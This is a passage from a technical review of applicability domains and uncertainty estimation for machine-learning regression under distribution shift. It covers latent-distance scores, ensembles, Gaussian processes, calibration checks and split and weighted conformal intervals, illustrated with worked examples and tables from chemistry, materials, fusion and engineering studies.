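To test the count, they simulated a quantity across Europe and trained two random forests, one on 100 scattered samples and the other on 100 samples in ten clusters. They used each forest to predict the quantity in all 82,405 map cells. They then used cross-validation errors to fit curves that estimate the RMSE from either the index or the count, and compared these estimates with the true errors.

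| | Scattered samples | Clustered samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation RMSE | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Share of the map inside the area | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| True RMSE inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| R² of the error curve from the index | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| R² of the error curve from the count | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The count predicted the error better in both cases, by a larger margin for the clustered samples. Inside the area, errors ranged from above the cross-validation figure in cells with low counts to well below it in cells with high counts. The area's average error may therefore be far from the error at the particular place a user is interested in.

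The R² values describe averages over groups of cells with similar scores, and the errors of individual cells vary more. The results also come from only two models of one invented quantity. For the clustered samples, the count greatly overestimated the error in some places. Schumacher and colleagues point out that a single training point can be enough where the label is nearly constant and has little noise.

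Their real example is a map of plant species richness in South America, based on 703 sites. In the western Amazon the dissimilarity index is low, which would normally suggest that predictions are reliable, but the count is also low, which means the predictions depend on very few similar sites. The true richness of the unsampled places is unknown, so the example can't show which score is right.

### Distance inside a neural network

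A neural network computes its prediction in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The numbers in the last layer before the output are the network's *latent representation* of the input. Training adjusts them to help predict the label, so they should depend strongly on the features that matter for that prediction and only weakly on others.

Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, proposed measuring the distance to the nearest training points in this representation. They trained a network to predict the energy difference between two spin states, using 1,901 metal complexes (molecules with a metal atom at the centre). They tested it on 116 complexes from a database of experimentally known structures, chosen to be unlike the training data. The MAE was 1.5 kcal/mol on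 the training data and 8.6 kcal/mol on the new complexes.

When Janet and colleagues ranked the complexes by distance in the original 155 features, they could keep 64 of them with an MAE below 6 kcal/mol, but no cut-off brought the MAE below 5. With latent distance, they could keep 76 with an MAE below 6, or about 30 with an MAE of 3. Latent distance had a similar advantage on a much larger set of small organic molecules, where large errors were as common at short feature distances as at long ones.

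A latent distance has no units, so they converted it into an error estimate. They assumed that errors follow a normal distribution whose variance has a fixed part and a part that grows with the distance, and fitted both parts to about 20 of the 116 complexes. With this estimate, 92% of all errors were within two estimated standard deviations, compared with 77% for an ensemble, which uses the disagreement among several networks as its uncertainty estimate.

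This comparison gives latent distance an advantage, because its scale was set using labelled complexes from the test set. Both methods correlated about equally strongly with the size of the error. Both also missed some errors. For one manganese complex, the prediction was off by 32 kcal/mol, while latent distance gave a standard deviation of 9.4 kcal/mol and the ensemble gave 2.5.

Latent distance needs no second model and no expert to choose the weights, but a network can discard information that would have revealed an unfamiliar input. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, show how this happens in models of atomic energies and forces. The last hidden layer of their networks depends on only 17 numbers. Describing the arrangement of N neighbours around an atom takes 3N − 3 numbers,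 which is already 18 for seven neighbours. Different arrangements can therefore have the same latent representation, which makes the latent distance between them zero.

As alternatives, they tried several scores based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster of training atoms. One used a compressed version of the 7,194 numbers the network computes before it narrows them down. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the force error and whether the score flagged crystals stretched far beyond their normal size.

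| Score | Held-out data from the training source | Data from a different source | Flags stretched crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.18 | 0.47 | yes |
| Earlier numbers, compressed | 0.38 | 0.60 | no |
| Earlier numbers, rescaled and compressed | 0.38 | 0.54 | yes |
| Disagreement of three networks | 0.72 | 0.85 | yes |

The second score had the best correlation of the three distances but failed to flag stretched crystals. As a crystal stretches, atoms move out of each other's range and the numbers describing their surroundings shrink towards zero. Zero lies within the broad spread of the training data, so the score treats an almost isolated atom as normal. Lysogorskiy and colleagues found the fault because they knew that a stretched crystal should be flagged. If they had looked only at the correlations, they would have chosen the wrong score. They fixed it by rescaling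 the numbers to a standard length and recording the original length separately.

The three networks beat every distance here, although they take about three times as much computation to train and run. In contrast, *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) reports that latent distances did better than ensembles on a catalysis task, provided that the representation stayed the same when the molecule rotated. The best distance for judging one network's predictions came from the latent representation of a different, less accurate network, so a representation that is good for prediction is evidently not always good for measuring distance.

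The user also has to choose how to combine the scores of individual atoms. Suppose one atom beside a defect in a crystal of 1,000 atoms has a score of 10 and the rest have 0.5. The average is 0.51, too close to 0.5 to reveal the defect, whereas the maximum is 10. Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) found in *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* that averaged uncertainty scores lose sensitivity to defects as the simulated block of material grows.

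*Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Temperature-Induced Solid-Solid Phase Transitions in Inorganic Materials* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to measure latent distance. Learned weights can also be wrong, for the same reason as the importances in a random forest. If none of the training chemicals has a halogen beside its carbonyl group, the network has no data from which to learn that the halogen matters, so it may give the toxic ester and a plain one nearly the same latent representation.

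### Scoring the input together with the prediction

All of these scores rate the input and leave the predicted value out. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, rate the two together. Their score is the likelihood that the input x and the prediction ŷ would occur as a pair in the training data. It has two parts:

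log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x).

The first is high if the input is familiar. The second is high if the predicted value is plausible for that input.

To estimate the likelihood, they train a second network, a *diffusion model*, on pairs of inputs and true labels. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by gradually removing the noise. Running the process backwards turns a pair into noise, and how much this stretches or compresses the space around the pair gives its likelihood. For each new input, they compute the likelihood of the input paired with its prediction, which doesn't require the true label. They flag the pair if its log-likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small sample of training cases, such as 32.

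They call the score a certificate, but it doesn't guarantee anything. Their argument is that if a model's average error ε over the training distribution is small, the error can be large only where pairs are rare. More exactly, for any α between 0 and 1,

error ≤ ε^α / p(x, y)

for all but a share ε^(1−α) of cases. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 / p(x, y) in at least 90% of cases. But these are cases from the training distribution, and y is the true label. Replacing y with ŷ assumes that the two are already close, which is exactly what the user wants to find out. Raonić and colleagues themselves call the relation heuristic, so the case for the score depends on their experiments.

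In the table, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prediction with a large error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen one with a small error. The last column gives the share of cases in which the flag correctly indicated whether the error was large.

| Task | What differed in the test cases | AUROC | Flag correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | Wider range of starting waves | 0.936 | 85.5% |
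| Fluid flow, trained on one family of flows | Five more families | 0.999 | 99.4% |
| Fluid flow, trained on three families | Three more families | 0.992 | 94.7% |
| Humidity 12 hours ahead, trained on South America | Three other regions | 0.992 | 95.6% |
| Outlines of brain tumours | Tumour grade, scan type or viewing angle | 0.808 | 74.3% |

Part of this success comes from the design of the tests. When most of the large errors are in one group of flows or one continent and most of the small errors are in another, a score that separates the groups will do very well, even if it ranks cases poorly within each group.

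The model trained on three families of flows gives the best evidence for including the prediction in the score. One of these families was so chaotic that the model predicted it badly despite having trained on it. These flows looked the most familiar when scored by the likelihood of the input alone, and the flag was right only 40.4% of the time. With the prediction included, it was right 94.7% of the time. No measure of how unfamiliar the input is could have caught this failure, because the model had trained on flows like these. However, Raonić and colleagues left the chaotic family out when they set the threshold for this test. A user who didn't know which family was difficult would have included it, and might have ended up with a more lenient threshold.

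The score also needs an expert to decide which parts of the data matter. In the brain scan example, most of each scan is background and most of each tumour outline is empty, so Raonić and colleagues replaced the background with faint noise when they trained the diffusion model. Without this step, the relationship between likelihood and accuracy reversed. Many of the highest likelihoods went to scans in which the model had missed the tumour completely, because an empty outline resembles most of the training data.

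The score also cannot be used to choose between models. On the wave equation, one network had higher likelihoods than two others but larger errors.

Including the prediction doesn't help when the relation between inputs and labels has changed, as with the new supplier's raw material in the vaccine plant. The readings and the predicted yield both look like those of earlier batches, so their joint likelihood is high even though the prediction is wrong.

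## Uncertainty estimates and prediction intervals under distribution shift

An *uncertainty estimate* is a measure of how large a prediction's error may be, in the units of the label. Most distance scores aren't in those units, so a plant engineer can't tell from a Mahalanobis distance of 3.8 whether a yield forecast could be off by 1% or by 50%. A prediction interval expresses the estimate as a range, and the interval's *coverage* is the share of cases whose true value falls inside. Some methods derive the estimate from how much the model's prediction could have varied, while conformal methods derive it from the model's errors on calibration data.

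### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task with something varied between them. If S models predict y₁ to y_S for an input, the ensemble's prediction is their average and its uncertainty estimate is their standard deviation:

μ = (1/S) Σ yₛ

u = √(Σ(yₛ − μ)² / (S − 1)).

*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to vary the models in an ensemble. A bootstrap ensemble trains each network on a random resample of the training data, in which some cases appear more than once and others not at all. A random-initialization ensemble starts each network from different parameters. A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at different points in training. A dropout ensemble switches off a random part of one network each time it predicts.

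The spread reflects ignorance, which specialists call epistemic uncertainty, but not the noise in the labels, which they call aleatoric. To include noise, each network can be trained to output a variance σₛ² as well as a prediction. The total variance is then

(1/S) Σ σₛ² + (1/S) Σ(yₛ − μ)².

The spread between refitted models can grow away from the training data and still be far smaller than the error. For the straight line fitted to five points of a sine curve, leaving out each point in turn gives five slightly different lines. The spread of their predictions is 0.013 at x = 0, 0.039 at x = 2 and 0.057 at x = 3. But at x = 3 their average prediction is 2.61 and the true value is 0.14, so the error is 43 times the spread.

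Fitting lines to other subsets of the training points doesn't bring the prediction at x = 3 near the true value of 0.14. A least-squares line is a weighted average of the lines through pairs of training points, and at x = 3 all of those lines lie between 2.05 and 2.88. A line fitted to any subset therefore predicts a value in that range, even if some points count more than once, as in a bootstrap. Training a million lines would measure their spread more precisely, but the spread doesn't include the error that all the lines share by being straight.

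A more varied ensemble would have given a better uncertainty estimate. The line and a multiple of sin x fitted to the same points predict 2.59 and 0.14, with an average of 1.37 and a spread of 1.73. That spread is larger than the average's error of 1.23, but the modeller would have had to think of including a curve.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function's values at any set of inputs as draws from a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs x and x′ vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

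k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the typical size of the function's values and ℓ is the distance over which they stay similar. Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, **k** the list of kernel values between the query and each training input, y the training labels and σ² the variance of the noise. If the assumed average before seeing any data is zero, the prediction and its variance are

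μ(x) = **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**,

where I is the identity matrix. A 95% interval for a new measurement is μ ± 1.96√(v + σ²).

The variance formula starts with the variance before any data and subtracts the reduction due to the training cases. Far from the data, the entries of **k** shrink to zero, so the prediction returns to zero and the variance to s². Once the kernel's settings are fixed, v at a given query depends on where the training inputs are but not on their labels, which makes it a kind of distance score in squared units of the label.

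The choice of kernel affects predictions most where there are no data. With the squared-exponential kernel, s = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and almost no noise, the sine example gives a prediction of about 0 at x = 3 and a 95% interval from −1.96 to 1.96. This interval contains the true value, but it also covers the sine's entire range. The kernel s²xx′ allows only straight lines through the origin. With a large s and noise of 0.033, it gives an interval from about 2.46 to 2.73, which excludes the true value. Both models fit all five training points to within 0.05.

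Henning (2026) points out in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that where data are rare, the model's assumption determines the answer. Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) tested this in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, using a function that describes how momentum is shared among the quarks in a proton. They chose the true function and simulated 248 measurements of it, so they could compare each method's uncertainty with its error. Gaussian processes and neural-network ensembles that produced similar central curves had markedly different uncertainties, partly because of the kernel and partly because of whether the fit accounted for correlations between the measurement errors.

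### Comparing residuals with stated uncertainties

Given control data, a modeller can check an uncertainty estimate by dividing each residual by the uncertainty stated for that case:

Z = (y − ŷ) / u.

*The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) shows that if the errors are unbiased and each stated uncertainty u is the true standard deviation of its error, then Z, the error divided by u, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever the shape of the error distribution. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) favors testing whether the mean of Z² is 1, because a constant bias doesn't affect the variance. If every error were exactly twice its u, the variance of Z would be 0 but the mean of Z² would be 4. Doubling every u would reduce the mean of Z² to 1.

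*Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) warns that mistakes can cancel out when the average squared error is compared with the average squared uncertainty. Suppose two cases have errors of 1 and 3 and stated uncertainties of 3 and 1. Both averages are 5, which looks perfect, even though the model is more confident in the case with the larger error. The mean of Z² is 4.6, which reveals the mismatch.

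The mean of Z² can be 1 even when the stated uncertainties are too small for some groups of cases and too large for others. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) therefore sorts the cases by stated uncertainty, divides them into groups of equal size and rescales each group separately. This requires a lot of control data. According to *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), a reliable test of the mean of Z² can need 1,000 cases per group when extreme values of Z are common. A single case with the sine ensemble's ratio of −43 would add more than 1.8 to the mean of Z² over 1,000 cases, and a smaller sample would probably not include such a case.

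### How well ensemble spread follows error

In 2024, Khurshid and colleagues compared eight methods of judging predictions on seven regression models and five public datasets, on subjects such as house prices and wine quality. For each method, they ranked the test cases from most to least trustworthy and found what share they could accept before the average error passed a set limit. The table shows some of the results.

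| Method | Average share accepted | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 62.1% | 48–75% |
| Leverage | 47.9% | 27–68% |
| Average distance to five nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 33–69% |
| Bayesian neural network | 44.6% | 26–66% |
| Gaussian process variance | 36.2% | 9–70% |
| Random forest spread | 30.1% | 0–47% |

A Bayesian neural network gives each of its parameters a probability distribution and estimates uncertainty from the spread of its predictions over repeated draws from those distributions. When Khurshid and colleagues used it to assess its own predictions instead of another model's, the share rose from 44.6% to 67.9%. Part of this rise may come from a difference in accuracy, since a more accurate model stays under the limit for longer. But the rise is also consistent with the success of the ensemble, which consisted of copies of the model being assessed. The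 Gaussian process was only used to assess other models' predictions, so its low score is weak evidence of how well its variance describes its own errors.

Khurshid and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the comparison doesn't cover distribution shift. Kurniawan and colleagues tested ensembles outside their training data. They trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict the energies and forces in groups of carbon atoms, using 90% of 4,788 arrangements taken from diamond, graphite and graphene. They then used the networks to calculate properties of whole crystals, such as how the energy changes when a crystal is squeezed or stretched. As the errors grew, the spread of the networks' predictions often levelled off and sometimes shrank.

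Results from a fusion surrogate are more encouraging. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) deals with tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. A stretched plasma can drift up or down into the wall, and operators need to know how fast the drift would grow. A program called MEQ-FGE-L calculates this growth rate in about three minutes, while the surrogate predicts it in 35 milliseconds. The researchers trained the surrogate on data from Alcator C-Mod, an experimental tokamak at MIT, and on simulated cases for a newer machine, SPARC.

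The spread of an ensemble of five surrogate models increased with the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Neither score uses labels, so this correlation shows only that the two scores agree. The test errors are better evidence that the spread is related to accuracy. The MAE was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the smallest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the largest. Some of this difference may arise because fast-growing instabilities have both larger spreads and larger errors.

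To get 90% intervals, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the spread by 2.13 instead of the usual 1.64 because they had only five surrogates. The intervals covered 89.2% of C-Mod cases and 86.8% of SPARC cases, but only 81.4% of the SPARC cases with the most elongated plasmas or the highest relative pressures. The intervals widened as the cases became less familiar, but not enough. Because all the labels came from MEQ-FGE-L, these figures measure agreement with that program, not with a real plasma.

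A version was also trained on C-Mod alone and used on SPARC cases whose main parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. A case was flagged if its spread was more than twice the average on validation data.

| SPARC cases that overlap with C-Mod | Trained on C-Mod only | Trained on both machines |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, per second | 18.7 | 8.1 |
| Average spread, per second | 24.3 | 7.6 |
| Share of cases flagged | 67% | 12% |

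Here the spread was useful as a warning of the move to a new machine, and its size was roughly right. In the sine example it was far too small, because the straight lines could hardly differ from each other, whereas the surrogates' predictions for SPARC could differ in many ways. A user with no labels from the new setting can't tell which situation applies.

### Split conformal intervals

Conformal methods avoid relying on a model's own account of its uncertainty. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes the split version, which works with any model. For 90% coverage, the steps are:

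1. Train the model on some of the labelled cases and keep m others as control data.
2. Compute the absolute residual, |y − ŷ|, for each control case.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9(m + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new input, give the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With nine control cases, the position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so q is the largest of the nine errors. With eight, the position is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth error, so only an infinitely wide interval would satisfy the guarantee. A finite interval therefore needs at least nine cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

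This works because, if the nine known cases and the new one come from the same pool in random order, each is equally likely to have the largest error. The new case therefore has a one in ten chance of having a larger error than the other nine, and otherwise its true value falls inside the interval. Ties can only raise the coverage. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, so a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with wider intervals.

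It does assume that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Suppose the nine control cases in the sine example lie at x = −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 0.8. The line's largest error on them is 0.046, so its interval at x = 3 runs from 2.55 to 2.64, but the true value is 0.14. A case at x = 3 could not have come from the same pool as the control cases, so its error isn't equally likely to take any rank among theirs.

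Exchangeability can also fail when nothing appears to have shifted. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted how many cycles simulated aircraft engines had left before failure, using many rows of data from each engine. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal intervals with a 95% target covered 96% of cases from new engines. When they picked calibration rows at random, the same engines appeared in both the training and calibration data. This made the calibration errors too small, and coverage on new engines fell to 90%. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage was 90% when calibrating on whole engines and 78% when calibrating on random rows.

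### What the guarantee averages over

The guaranteed coverage is an average over new cases. If the intervals contain the true value for all of an easy 90% of cases and for none of the hard 10%, they meet a 90% guarantee exactly, but a user whose cases all fall in that 10% gets no coverage.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over the control sets the modeller might have drawn. An unlucky set contains only small errors and makes q too small. With nine control cases, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine errors come from the smallest 80% of the error distribution, in which case true coverage falls below 80%. With 99 control cases, coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how to guard against an unlucky draw by aiming for higher coverage than required.

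A modeller can at least make the interval's width vary from case to case by replacing |y − ŷ| in step 2 with |y − ŷ| / u, where u is any uncertainty estimate. The interval then becomes ŷ ± qu. The average guarantee still holds, and if u is good, hard cases get wider intervals. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) instead starts from a model that predicts lower and upper limits for the label, then shifts both by an amount set from the control data.

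Lawal and colleagues measured how these methods perform as new cases move away from the training data. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target coverage of 95%. In the mildest test, they split the data at random. In the next, the new cases overlapped with the training data but were skewed towards one end of a variable, such as the age of concrete or the air temperature at a power plant. In the hardest, the new cases in five datasets were entirely outside the training range, and in the other two the relation between inputs and labels changed. The table gives average coverage and interval width for six of the methods, with width as a fraction of the label's full range.

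| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Worst subgroup, overlapping shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal with Gaussian process widths | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
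| Weighted CQR | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of those answered | 0.36 |

The conformal methods met their coverage guarantee on the random splits, where no dataset had coverage below 94.6%. Under the hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval covered between 40% and 75% of cases on average. Their coverage was much lower on the five datasets beyond the training range (46%) than on the two where the relation had changed (81%).

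The models behind split conformal and CQR in these tests were decision trees, which predict a constant beyond the edge of their training data. In one dataset, used to predict buildings' heating load, the new buildings had more glazing than any in the training data. CQR's average prediction for them was 22.8 kWh/m², the same as at the highest level of glazing in its training data, while the actual average was 25.4. Its intervals contained the actual heating load for 4% of these buildings. The control data used to correct the intervals came from less glazed buildings, so the correction didn't suit the new ones.

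As with the sine lines, the neural-network ensembles tended to give wider intervals where their errors were larger (the median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65), but the intervals were still too narrow.

The Gaussian process reached higher coverage with very wide intervals, whose width depended on the kernel. On a dataset of ship engine wear, the squared-exponential kernel's intervals covered every case at speeds above the training range, but they were twice as wide as the label's full range. The kernels that did best on held-out training data gave 80% coverage with narrower intervals. On the heating data, choosing the kernel the same way raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvements on held-out training data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under the hard shift, so modellers can't rely on held-out training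 data to find the right settings for a new region.

### Weighting the control data

If only the inputs have shifted, and the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, weighting can restore the guarantee. Let w(x) be how many times more common inputs like x are among the new cases than among the control data. Control cases that resemble the new ones then count for more. As *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out, control case i gets the share

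pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

where the sum runs over the control cases and x is the new input. The new case gets the remaining share, w(x) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)). Because its error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. For 90% coverage, q is the smallest error at which the shares, added up from the smallest error to the largest, reach 90%.

With nine control cases and all weights equal to 1, each case has a share of 10%, so q is again the largest of the nine errors. If the new input is of a kind that has become twice as common, its weight is 2 while the others stay at 1. Its share is then 2/11, or 18%, which leaves only 82% for the nine control cases. Because this is below the required 90%, the interval is infinite, which is equivalent to making no prediction. With 99 control cases of weight 1, the interval would stay finite as long as the new input's weight was no more than 11.

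*KMM-CP* (2026) states that the guarantee requires the weights to be correct and any kind of input that can occur among the new cases to be possible among the control data too. At x = 3 in the sine example, there are no control cases to give more weight to, so w(x) is infinite, and the interval is rightly infinite too. Even where both conditions hold, coverage is restored only on average.

To estimate the weights in practice, Lawal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and converted its output into weights. This requires only a batch of unlabeled new inputs. On the six datasets where they could also calculate the exact weights, CQR covered 91% of cases under the overlapping shift, and weighted CQR covered 95% of the cases it answered. In the worst subgroup, coverage rose from 83% to 92%.

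The cost was a large number of infinite intervals. Heavy weights on a few control cases have the same effect as a smaller control set, whose effective size is

(Σw)² / Σw².

Nine equal weights give an effective size of 9, but if one weight is 9 and the other eight are 1, the effective size is only 3.2. Under the overlapping shift, a dataset on the resistance of yacht hulls had an effective size of 7, and weighted CQR gave infinite intervals for 76% of its cases. For the concrete dataset, which had an effective size of 38, the figure was 26%. Better estimates of the weights wouldn't have helped, because the exact weights gave infinite intervals slightly more often (28% of cases on average, against 26% with estimated weights).

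On the five datasets whose new cases lay beyond the training range, weighted conformalized quantile regression (CQR) gave infinite intervals for 98% of cases. The few finite intervals weren't always reliable. For concrete older than any in the training data, the method gave finite intervals for only 3% of cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

Weighting can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and target, because the weights depend only on the inputs. One of the two datasets with such a change came from a cheap air-quality sensor, calibrated before December and then used through the winter. The readings stayed almost entirely within their earlier ranges, but the cold and the sensor's ageing changed how they related to the true carbon monoxide level. Weighted CQR still gave finite intervals for 32% of the winter hours, and 95% of those intervals contained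 the true level, a good result that the method didn't guarantee.

### Structural similarity as a check on the intervals

Weighting has to be redone for every new batch of inputs. A simpler option is to keep the ordinary intervals and use a distance score to identify cases where they are less likely to contain the true value. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson tested this on chemical data in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (*ACS Omega*, 2026).

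In one study, researchers used 21 public datasets on how strongly compounds act on a biological target, with 199 to 5,012 compounds each. They trained random forest regression models on molecular fingerprints and built conformal intervals meant to contain the true value 68% of the time, scaled by the disagreement among the trees. To create a shift, they grouped similar compounds into clusters and tested each model on clusters it hadn't been trained on. For the enzyme COX-2, coverage was 69% on a random test set and 61% on a set of unfamiliar clusters.

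Their rule for the applicability domain uses only structure. For each compound, they found the average Tanimoto distance to its three nearest training compounds, d̄. They compared it with the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity among the training compounds:

z = (d̄ − mean) / standard deviation.

A compound is outside the domain if its distance from its neighbours is about 1.64 or more standard deviations above the average for training compounds. In a normal distribution, values this high occur about 5% of the time. If training compounds are on average 0.40 from their neighbours with a standard deviation of 0.10, the limit is about 0.56.

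They applied the same rule to classification models, which predict whether a compound is active. For these models, the uncertainty estimate is a probability from the Venn-ABERS method, which uses control data to calculate two probabilities that the compound is active, p₀ if it is treated as inactive and p₁ if it is treated as active. The method combines them as p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), so if p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.7, the result is 0.64. The method's guarantee also assumes that new compounds resemble the old ones.

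Hosni and colleagues scored each model type's uncertainty estimates with five measures. The ranges in the table run from the least favourable measure and test set to the most favourable. "Significant" means statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Data and type of shift | Method | Estimates better inside the domain | Better and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 public potency datasets, unfamiliar clusters | Conformal | 60–95% of datasets | 0–20% |
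| Syngenta oil–water solubility, four later periods | Conformal | 50–100% of periods | 0–100% |
| 12 public activity datasets, later compounds | Venn-ABERS | 25–92% of datasets | 0–50% |
| 12 public toxicity datasets, later compounds | Venn-ABERS | 67–100% of datasets | 0% |
| Syngenta persistence in soil, four later periods | Venn-ABERS | 75–100% of periods | 0% |

Estimates were usually better inside the domain, but the evidence is weaker than the upper ends of these ranges suggest. One of the five measures for the conformal intervals is width, which accounts for the 20% and the 100% in the last column. A good method should produce wider intervals for unfamiliar compounds, so the extra width doesn't show that the intervals became less reliable. Coverage is the more direct test. On the public potency data, it was lower outside the domain 75% of the time, but none of the differences were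 significant after correction. On the Syngenta solubility data, the difference was significant in one of the four periods. Small samples may partly explain why so few differences were significant, especially for the toxicity datasets, where only 4 to 20 compounds in each test set were outside the domain.

Coverage inside the domain didn't always reach the guaranteed 68% either. On the public potency data, average coverage inside never reached 68%, though it came very close for several datasets. On the solubility data, coverage inside passed 68% in two periods and nearly did in a third, while coverage outside never reached it. Syngenta, an agrochemical company, funded the study and employs one of its authors. They present it as a proof of concept and don't claim that their rule is the best one.

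The rule can also exclude many compounds. It placed 15 to 39% of Syngenta's later compounds outside the domain, and 57 to 96% of those in the public activity datasets.

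## Setting the boundary with held-out control data

A distance score ranks queries, but the user still has to choose a cut-off beyond which to stop trusting the model. Held-out control data let the user measure how large the errors are on either side of a cut-off. Many of the usual cut-offs, such as three times the average leverage or the 95th percentile of the training distances, depend only on the training inputs and so don't take those errors into account.

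### Error as a function of distance

One way to measure how error grows with distance is to make a known case artificially unfamiliar. Watson, Cortes-Ciriano and Watson (2020), in *A semi-supervised learning framework for quantitative structure–activity regression modelling*, did this with 13,533 compounds that inhibit the growth of the malaria parasite:

1. Choose a control compound and a distance δ.
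2. Remove every compound whose Tanimoto distance from the control compound is less than δ.
3. Refit the model on the rest, predict the control compound's potency and record the residual.
4. Repeat for every compound and for ten values of δ between 0 and 1.

Following this procedure exactly takes 135,330 fits for each type of model. The residuals then give two curves, β(δ) and ε(δ). With the labels rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the true value at distance δ is roughly β(δ) times the prediction ŷ, with an error whose standard deviation is ε(δ). If β is 1, the prediction needs no adjustment. If β is 0.5, a prediction two standard deviations above the average should be reduced to one standard deviation above it. If β is 0, the model adds no information and the best guess is the average.

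Predictions got worse with distance for both random forests and ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large coefficients. Ridge models for 24 other biological targets showed about the same pattern. A user could set a cut-off from such a curve by finding the largest δ at which the error is still acceptable. Watson and colleagues preferred to keep distant compounds and shrink their predictions.

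A larger δ also leaves fewer training compounds, which by itself raises the error. The paper notes that its plots for the 24 targets don't correct for this. Refitting the model after removing the same number of compounds at random would show how much of the rise in error comes from distance.

A more serious problem is that refitting without nearby points can understate the error outside the range of the training data. In the example of a straight line fitted to five points of a sine curve, each point serves in turn as the control case. Removing all points closer than 0.5 to the control case removes only the control case itself, and the refitted lines miss by 0.05 on average. Removing all points closer than 1 raises the average error to 0.10. Yet the line fitted to all five points is off by 0.82 at x = 2, which is also at a distance of 1 from the nearest training point. The refits measured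 errors only between −1 and 1, where the sine curve is nearly straight.

### A density score and four standards of reliability

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, developed a procedure for setting a cut-off for any regression model that uses a table of features. Their distance score compares the kernel density f at the query with the highest density at any training case:

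d = 1 − f(x) / max f(xᵢ).

A score of d = 0 means the query lies where the training data are densest. Each training case is given a dome instead of a bell curve. The dome falls to zero at a fixed distance, so d is exactly 1 when no training case is within that distance. In the sine example, with domes that reach 1 unit in each direction, d is 0.3 at x = 1, 0.7 at x = 1.5, and 1 at both x = 2 and x = 3, because d stays at 1 however far the query is beyond the domes.

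To choose a threshold for d, they need to know which control cases the model handles reliably. There is no single definition of reliable, so they tried four:

| Standard | A control case counts as reliable if |
|---|---|
| Chemical kinship | chemists consider the material similar to the training materials |
| Single residual | its error is smaller than the average distance of the training labels from their mean |
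| Grouped error | the RMSE of its group is smaller than the standard deviation of the training labels |
| Honest uncertainty | its group's stated uncertainties match the errors better than a naive model's would |

The last three standards all require a reliable model to beat a naive model that always predicts the mean. The fourth standard uses each residual divided by its stated uncertainty, and measures the area between the cumulative distribution of these ratios and that of a standard normal distribution. The naive model's stated uncertainty is the standard deviation of the labels. A model can therefore meet the fourth standard with large errors, as long as its stated uncertainties are large to match.

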